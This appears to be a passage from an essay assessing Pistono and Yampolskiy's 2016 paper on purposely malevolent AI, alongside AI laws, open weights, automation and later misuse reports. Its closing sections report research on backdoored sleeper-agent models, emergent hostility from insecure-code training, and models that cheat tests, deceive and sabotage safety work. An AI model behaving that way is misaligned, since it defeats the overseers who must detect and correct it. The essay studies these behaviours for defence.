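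In the United States, the nearest equivalents are state laws. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 for developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They will have 72 hours to report a critical incident and face a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, beginning in 2028, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

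The Illinois audits come closest to what Pistono and Yampolskiy wanted, because outsiders will examine what a company does. But none of the three laws requires a developer to get a board's permission before starting a research project. The laws target only one of the paper's eleven kinds of actor, corporations, and only the largest of those. They don't cover a foreign army or a criminal who adapts somebody else's model. The laws are much better suited to catching accidents at big companies than to stopping malice.

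### Closed code and open models

Pistono and Yampolskiy base their argument about secrecy on Kerckhoffs's principle, a nineteenth-century rule of cryptography that a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. They conclude that closed code helps anyone building a harmful AI to hide it, and they call all non-free software and hardware unethical, though they admit that a worldwide ban is extremely unlikely. The principle doesn't support conclusions this strong, because even though engineers shouldn't depend on secrecy, publishing a program doesn't make it safe.

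They also concede that open code could help people with little technical skill turn a safe AI into a harmful one, and that they see no clear way to prevent this. They still lean towards openness because more people have historically tried to repair systems than to damage them. However, the number of people on each side is a poor guide if one successful attack can do lasting harm.

The present debate is mostly about open-weight models. Anyone can download and alter their weights, the billions of numbers that determine how a model responds. The paper's case for public inspection is weaker for these models, because a programmer may spot a hidden backdoor in source code, but nobody can find one by reading billions of numbers. But the paper's concession has become more important. In *BadLlama* (2023), Pranav Gade and colleagues removed the safety training from a version of Meta's Llama 2 for less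 than $200. A company can cut off a customer who misuses a closed model, but it cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded.

Openness has advantages that Pistono and Yampolskiy foresaw. Independent researchers can study an open model without its maker's permission, and a few corporations or governments find it harder to keep the technology to themselves. In 2024, the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration found too little evidence to justify restricting open weights and recommended monitoring the risks instead. Before OpenAI released an open-weight model in 2025, its researchers trained a copy to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and hacking, and found that it added little to what other open models could already do. That result applies to one model, and each more capable release would need a new test.

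Closed models give defenders time to prepare. Broady, Dunson and Barr (2026) mention in *Rethinking Automation Risk* that Anthropic and OpenAI have delayed the general release of very powerful models until key industries could improve their security. Pistono and Yampolskiy had welcomed OpenAI, then a new non-profit, as "a promising step in the right direction", but OpenAI now keeps its strongest models closed. Companies can keep weights closed without developing models in secret. The state laws require them to disclose their safety plans and report their failures, but not to publish their models. This addresses much of what worried Pistono and Yampolskiy and avoids the risk they conceded.

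### How a harmful AI might profit from unemployment

The paper's section on the economy returns to Pistono's 2012 forecast. He and Yampolskiy imagine a harmful AI that offers its services to companies at almost no cost. Companies accept in order to raise their profits, and the AI gradually becomes the main provider of services in food, power, transport and finance. Governments disagree about whether technological unemployment exists and what to do about it, so they don't organise any opposition. Pistono and Yampolskiy think an AI could dominate the market in this way within a decade, and that the permanent loss of more than half of all jobs would then be "the least worrisome outcome". Yampolskiy likewise classes technological unemployment as a mild danger in his taxonomy.

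Unemployment matters less in this scenario than it appears to. The AI gains power because companies depend on it, and they could depend on it just as heavily while keeping all their staff. Disagreement over jobs only makes governments slower to react.

The legal side of the scenario is weak. Pistono and Yampolskiy point out that American law treats a corporation as a person, and suggest that an AI could therefore run a network of them. Corporate personhood lets a company own property and sign contracts, but it does not let software serve as a director. In Delaware, where many large American companies are registered, every director must be a human being. The AI would need people to act for it, and Pistono and Yampolskiy do imagine staff who don't know who is giving the orders.

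### What the 47% and 54% measure

As evidence that mass unemployment may be coming, Pistono and Yampolskiy cite Pistono's book and two estimates. The better known, from Carl Frey and Michael Osborne's *The Future of Employment* (2013), put 47% of American employment at high risk of computerisation. With a group of machine-learning researchers, Frey and Osborne labelled 70 occupations by hand, giving a 1 to those that computers could take over completely and a 0 to the rest. They described each occupation by nine measures of skills that were hard to automate, such as finger dexterity, originality and negotiation. They fitted a statistical model to the labels and measures, and used it to give all 702 occupations a score, f. The formula P = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶠ) turned each score into a probability, and occupations with a probability above 0.7 employed 47% of workers in 2010.

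The model reproduced labels that Frey and Osborne had held back from it well, scoring 0.89 on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. But the labels were human judgements, so the test shows that the judgements were consistent, not that they were correct. Frey and Osborne also gave only a vague date, "perhaps a decade or two", and did not try to forecast which new jobs would appear. Their figure estimates what machines might become able to do, so it cannot be the "early sign" of unemployment that Pistono and Yampolskiy call it.

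The other estimate adds little independent evidence. In *The computerisation of European jobs*, written for Bruegel, Jeremy Bowles applied Frey and Osborne's probabilities to European employment and got an average of 54% across the 28 countries then in the EU. The figure was about 62% for Romania and 47% for the United Kingdom. He used the same probabilities for every country, so these differences reflect only the mix of occupations. If Frey and Osborne misjudged an occupation, Bowles's figures contain the same mistake.

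Other economists objected that machines take over individual tasks, and that people with the same job title often do different tasks. Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn (2016), in *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries*, used a survey of what individual workers do. They found that 9% of jobs were automatable, both on average across 21 countries and in the United States, because many workers in occupations predicted to be automated spend part of their time on tasks such as dealing with people face to face. A later OECD study of 32 countries put the share at 14%, as IZA World of Labor (2018) reported.

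Frey and Osborne's ranking of occupations has proved more accurate than their headline estimate. Broady and colleagues compared the ranking with American employment from 2019 to 2024 and found that occupations with high or moderate risk scores did worse than those with low scores, although wages rose in all three groups. Generative AI has since improved at the creative and social skills that Frey and Osborne expected to protect workers, but Broady and colleagues found that total employment still grew in the occupations where people can use it most. Richmond (2026), in *The AI jobs transition framework*, a report from OpenAI, estimates that 18% of American jobs are at relatively high risk of automation in the short term, but cautions that this is not a forecast of job losses.

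The lower estimates weaken the link between the paper and Pistono's book, but they do little to refute the scenario of an AI that makes itself indispensable, because that could happen without mass unemployment.

### Losing control without malice

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe a similar loss of human influence that requires neither a malicious person nor a scheming AI. They argue that economies and governments serve people reasonably well partly because they depend on human participation. Workers receive about 60% of American national income, and consumers account for about 70% of spending. Governments depend on taxpayers, soldiers and officials, who can refuse to cooperate. If AI does the same work better and more cheaply, companies that keep people in charge will lose business to rivals that use AI instead, and countries will face the same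 pressure from each other. Elections and oversight boards may survive, but the people in them may no longer control the AI systems that carry out policy.

Kulveit and colleagues think payments like the basic income that Pistono came to support could keep people comfortable while their share of economic power shrank towards nothing. A government that lived on taxes from AI companies would have less reason to listen to its citizens, as already happens in some states that live on oil revenue. Citizens who relied on its payments would also find it harder to resist the government.

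Their account is more plausible than the 2016 scenario because it relies on ordinary competition instead of a hidden mastermind, and no AI has to deceive anybody. It fits badly into Yampolskiy's table, which classifies single systems, because in their account every system may do just what its owner asked. Yampolskiy comes closest to covering this case when he briefly remarks that a group of AIs may be dangerous even if each one is safe alone.

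Petr Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, doubts that people would let this happen. In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), he objects that such scenarios include only feedback that makes matters worse and leave out protest, conflict and changes of mind. The same objection applies to Pistono and Yampolskiy, in whose scenario governments keep quarrelling while an AI takes over world trade. A partial answer, from Kulveit and colleagues, is that companies can spend their profits from AI on influencing laws and public opinion. Much then depends on timing, since workers have the most power to resist while employers still need them.

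### Open force and hidden control

Pistono and Yampolskiy think a malevolent AI would be very unlikely to use weapons except as a last resort, because armies are easy to notice and an attack would give people time to organise a defence. They attribute the human preference for open force to an evolutionary history that an AI would not share.

This makes sense for an AI that has its own long-term plans and that people could still defeat, but it does not fit the paper's main subject, an AI that somebody built for a purpose. A psychopath who wants to be remembered in history needs the world to notice, and a state may display its weapons to frighten others. Armed forces come first in the paper's list of actors, and robot soldiers, drones and cyber weapons are the main kinds of purposely dangerous AI in Yampolskiy's taxonomy.

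The argument also assumes an extraordinarily capable AI, one that could run companies around the world for years while predicting and avoiding whatever would arouse suspicion. Current models have part of that ability without being superintelligent. Joe Needham and colleagues reported in 2025 that leading models could tell tests from real use far more often than chance. But recognising a test is much easier than deceiving every bank, regulator and business partner for a decade.

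Other steps in the paper don't require such advanced AI. Companies will buy cheap AI labour whether or not anyone means harm, and lobbyists can already get unpopular laws passed. Criminals can use existing software for fraud or hacking, and governments can use it to watch their citizens. In each case a person chooses the goal and directs the work, so the AI doesn't need its own ambitions or the full range of human abilities.

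## How the paper was received, and what later misuse of AI says about it

Within days, MIT Technology Review covered the paper in *How to Create a Malevolent Artificial Intelligence*, which focused on the paper's argument against secrecy. New Scientist also covered it. In early June 2016, Pistono posted the full text on Steemit in *I am Federico Pistono, AI researcher* and announced a question session on Reddit for 6 June.

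Some of the coverage was careless. SiliconANGLE's *New research paper explains how to create a malevolent AI* (2016) placed both men at the University of Louisville, but only Yampolskiy worked there. Pistono had signed the paper as an independent researcher. SiliconANGLE also presented sentences from the paper as things the two had "told MIT Technology Review".

Popular Science's *Researchers Try To Preemptively Imagine The Worst Things A.I. Could Do* called the study "funded in part by Elon Musk", which makes the connection sound closer than it was. Musk and the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-maker, had given money to the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies. The institute recommended a $100,000 grant to the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute for *Evaluation of Safe Development Pathways for Artificial Superintelligence*, a project to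 model how people might come to build a superintelligence and which precautions would help. Seth Baum, the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's director, announced the grant in *FLI Artificial Superintelligence Project*. Yampolskiy was one of three people on the team, and in the paper he thanks Musk and the Future of Life Institute for partly funding his work through this grant. Pistono mentions no funding.

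Popular Science concluded that the dangers listed in the paper give us nothing new to fear from machines, because people have already carried out or threatened propaganda, the buying of legislatures, engineered diseases and nuclear war. The kinds of harm are mostly not new, but the magazine overlooked how many people each one takes. A coup, for example, needs willing soldiers and officials, and a capable AI might let a small group do without them.

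That June, Yampolskiy made his own case to the public in *Fighting malevolent AI*, published in The Conversation. He thinks robots becoming self-aware and rebelling, as in films, is probably the least likely route to a dangerous AI. As in his taxonomy, he ranks purposeful design as the most dangerous route, and he adds that it is the hardest to defend against. He compares himself to a medical researcher who studies how a disease spreads in order to fight it. By his estimate, only about 100 of the world's 10,000 AI researchers were working full-time on how advanced systems might fail. He also shortened the list of who might create a malevolent AI from eleven groups to nine, leaving out people who want to rule the world and people who are suicidal.

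The World Economic Forum reprinted the article under the headline *These researchers are deliberately designing a malevolent AI machine*, although the researchers were not designing any machine.

### Publishing attacks to help defenders

Pistono and Yampolskiy took their model from computer security, where a researcher who finds a flaw in a program usually first tells the company that makes it. The company sends users a correction, called a patch, and the researcher then publishes the details. Publication helps other programmers avoid the same mistake and gives companies that might have ignored a private warning a reason to act.

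MIT Technology Review described the custom a little differently, saying that security experts share what they know among themselves "but not beyond" so that they can fix a flaw before outsiders hear of it. Both descriptions are partly right, because experts usually disclose a flaw privately before making it public. This order matters a great deal for the analogy, since publication is fairly safe only once a patch exists.

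In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) examine whether computer security's custom of disclosing vulnerabilities suits AI research. They wrote after a dispute over GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in stages in 2019, fearing that people would use it to mass-produce fake news and reviews. Both sides borrowed arguments from computer security. OpenAI called the delay an experiment in "responsible disclosure", while critics replied that attackers would build such a model anyway and that defenders needed one to study.

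Shevlane and Dafoe argue that whether publication helps attackers more than defenders depends on how much it adds to what each can do. Attackers gain much only if they have the skill to use a method and would not have discovered it themselves. Defenders gain only if a remedy exists and they can get it to everybody who needs it. Software research often helps defenders, because a patch may take only weeks to write and reaches millions of computers automatically. Nuclear engineering research helps them much less, since knowing how to design a uranium centrifuge doesn't help anyone build a bunker.

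Shevlane and Dafoe argue that AI is often closer to the bad case, because its misuse tends to exploit people's habits rather than errors in code. In one example, criminals used synthetic speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone. This worked because people recognise each other by voice, a habit nobody can patch. Software that detects synthetic speech might help, but it would have to listen to private calls and would sometimes flag real people. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research makes misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases. They leave out the other benefits of open science, so this is not a general argument for secrecy.

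Pistono and Yampolskiy had partly anticipated the problem, since their rule for withholding details covers flaws that are "not quickly fixable". But the rule applies only to details that are not obvious, so they could still publish harmful details of such a flaw if they thought them obvious. They did so when they described how a group might prevent the creation of a world oversight board by spreading doubt about the dangers of AI or bribing a small country's government. Neither weakness can be fixed quickly, although lobbyists already knew about both.

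Not everyone agrees that obvious information is harmless. In a 2011 paper on information hazards, the risks of spreading true information, Bostrom pointed out that drawing attention to a known idea can be dangerous, because a wrongdoer may know many facts without noticing which ones matter. Pistono and Yampolskiy cite that paper for a definition of AI hazards but don't apply its warning to their own work.

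Publishing the paper posed little danger, because its advice is very general and anyone able to build an AGI would not need it. But that generality also weakens the comparison with computer security. A published exploit helps defenders because it identifies a particular flaw they can fix. Pistono and Yampolskiy left out such details, so they warned readers and listed who might create a malevolent AI, but gave them very little to fix.

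Pistono and Yampolskiy end by challenging other researchers to find and report specific problems that could lead to a harmful AI, and ask them to publish solutions before any "problematic source code". This is sensible when a solution is within reach, but when none is known, the researcher who found the problem would have to keep the code private, perhaps for years, and the people who might solve it could not examine it. As a compromise, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2018), in *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, suggest sharing dangerous findings only with organisations that meet security standards and accept inspections. They also ask, without answering, what the equivalent of a patch would be for an AI system.

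### Who has used the paper

The paper reached an academic audience in July 2016, when it was presented at a workshop on AI ethics in New York. Yampolskiy (2016) cited it that autumn in a timeline of AI failures, parts of which he took from his article for The Conversation.

*Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017), a survey of how to build machines that behave ethically, makes fuller use of the paper. One section of the survey, which Yampolskiy co-wrote, repeats the list of suspects almost word for word. The survey also adds a useful distinction between people who build an unethical system and people who corrupt an existing one. Its example of corrupting an existing system is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released in March 2016 and withdrew 16 hours later. Users had taught Tay to make offensive remarks by talking to it, which required no technical skill.

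The report by Brundage, Avin and colleagues doesn't cite the paper, although Yampolskiy co-wrote the report and attended the 2017 Oxford workshop on "bad actor" risks from which it grew. Its bibliography does include a magazine article of his. Shevlane and Dafoe don't cite the paper either, though they discuss the analogy on which it rests. Research on the malicious use of AI has grown enormously since 2016, but neither publication gives reason to credit Pistono and Yampolskiy with starting it.

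Yampolskiy has become one of the best-known pessimists about AI, and argues that nobody will ever be able to control a superintelligence. Pistono has said little about AI risk that attracted notice, in English or Italian. His clearest statement is still his June 2016 Steemit post, in which he presents the paper as a response to Stephen Hawking, Musk and others who had called for research on controlling AI.

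### Who has misused AI since

Governments and criminals, both on the 2016 list, appear often in the misuse reports that AI companies now publish. In October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had banned accounts behind Russian and Iranian influence campaigns, according to The Record's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026). The Russian operators ran a front research centre in Latin America and used ChatGPT to forge leaked documents, and some of their claims spread far enough that officials had to deny them. The Iranian operators invented seven journalists and placed nearly 100 articles under those names in about a dozen outlets. Their AI-written comments on social media seem to have attracted little attention.

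The local staff of the Russian centre apparently didn't know whom they were working for. Pistono and Yampolskiy had also imagined unwitting employees, but in their scenario an AI was secretly in charge. The centre's employers were people, and ChatGPT did some of the writing.

AI played a larger part in a criminal case that Anthropic described in August 2025. One hacker used Claude Code, the company's programming assistant, to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including hospitals, emergency services and government bodies. Claude helped to break into networks, chose which files to take, studied the victims' finances to decide how much to demand and drafted the threats, work that would once have taken a team of criminals. Some demands exceeded $500,000.

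All of these people used general-purpose products that millions use for ordinary work, rather than building a malevolent AI, even though the makers had trained those products to refuse such requests. The reason is probably cost, since training a leading model is far more expensive than paying for access to one. Even products advertised to criminals tend to be adaptations of existing models. WormGPT, a chatbot sold on hacking forums in 2023, was reportedly based on a free open model, and in 2025 the security firm Cato Networks found that newer versions ran on Grok and Mixtral, which were developed by commercial companies. Military weapons are the main exception, because armies pay for AI that is designed to kill.

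The record is also lopsided, since OpenAI and Anthropic can report only the customers they catch. They can't see what people do with open models on their own computers, and armies don't publish lists of their projects. Cults and fame-seekers may be missing simply because they are rare.

The paper's main remedy, a world board to review research proposals, would have had no reason to stop ChatGPT or Claude on grounds of malice, because the companies that built them did not intend these crimes. Surveillance of the finished products exposed the users. Brundage, Avin and colleagues had discussed this approach in 2018 as "central access licensing", in which a company keeps the model on its own computers and sets conditions for its use. They warned that it could also concentrate power in the companies that run such services, and reported that some members of the Oxford workshop thought this was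 the greatest danger.

### Models that researchers train to misbehave

Safety researchers are the clearest example of people who have built misbehaving AI on purpose. They do it openly and under controlled conditions, to find out whether anyone could detect or correct such a system, whereas the unethical safety researchers on the 2016 list create a danger to protect their funding.

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere trained language models to behave well until a particular cue appeared, and then to do something harmful. The hidden behaviour remained after the usual safety training and was most persistent in the largest models. One form of the training taught models to conceal the behaviour better. A year later, Samuel Marks and colleagues gave a model a secret objective and asked four teams to discover what it was. Three succeeded. The fourth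 team, which failed, could only converse with the model and had no access to its weights or training data.

Experiments like these give defenders a specific problem on which to test a remedy, which the 2016 paper did not. Near the end of that paper, Pistono and Yampolskiy mention the hope that safety researchers might one day repair a malevolent AI and make it friendly. Hubinger's results suggest that this would be difficult if the builder had hidden the fault well, and Pistono and Yampolskiy expected malicious builders to protect their systems against repair.

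### Hostility that nobody designed

For *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley, Daniel Tan and colleagues gave GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's main models, extra training on 6,000 examples in which an assistant supplied insecure code without telling the user it was insecure. The examples contained nothing about harming people. Yet when the researchers asked the retrained model a set of open questions unrelated to programming, about a fifth of its answers were harmful or hostile, including claims that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave no such answers to the same questions.

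The researchers then repeated the training with requests in which the user asked for insecure code for a computer security class. The code was just as bad, but the model did not become hostile, so the bad code alone was not the cause. A plausible explanation is that in the first training the model learned to act like an assistant that would secretly sabotage a user's work, and such an assistant would be unpleasant in other ways too.

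Later in 2025, researchers at Anthropic reported a similar effect in training closer to companies' usual practice. They told a model about ways to cheat on programming tests and then rewarded it for passing the tests. Once it learned to cheat, it also began to deceive people and sabotage research on AI safety. When they told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting, it still cheated, but most of the wider misbehaviour disappeared.

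These findings blur Pistono and Yampolskiy's distinction between intentional and unintentional routes to a harmful AI. Betley's team deliberately trained the model on bad code but didn't intend to make it hostile. A company that accidentally rewarded cheating would have intended neither the bad training nor the hostility, but could still end up with a model that acts as if an enemy had designed it. The builder's intention matters in court, but someone testing the finished model may be unable to tell from its behaviour whether the harm was intended, and would need to look for the same signs in every case.

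In 2025, researchers at OpenAI corrupted a model in this way and found that a few hundred examples of good behaviour undid most of the effect. This is somewhat encouraging, but a fault that someone has carefully hidden is much harder to repair.

The discovery suggests that making a model broadly hostile takes less skill than the 2016 paper implies, because a little narrow training can do it. But a broadly hostile model may also give bad advice to the malicious builder who made it, which makes it a poor tool for anyone who needs an obedient one.
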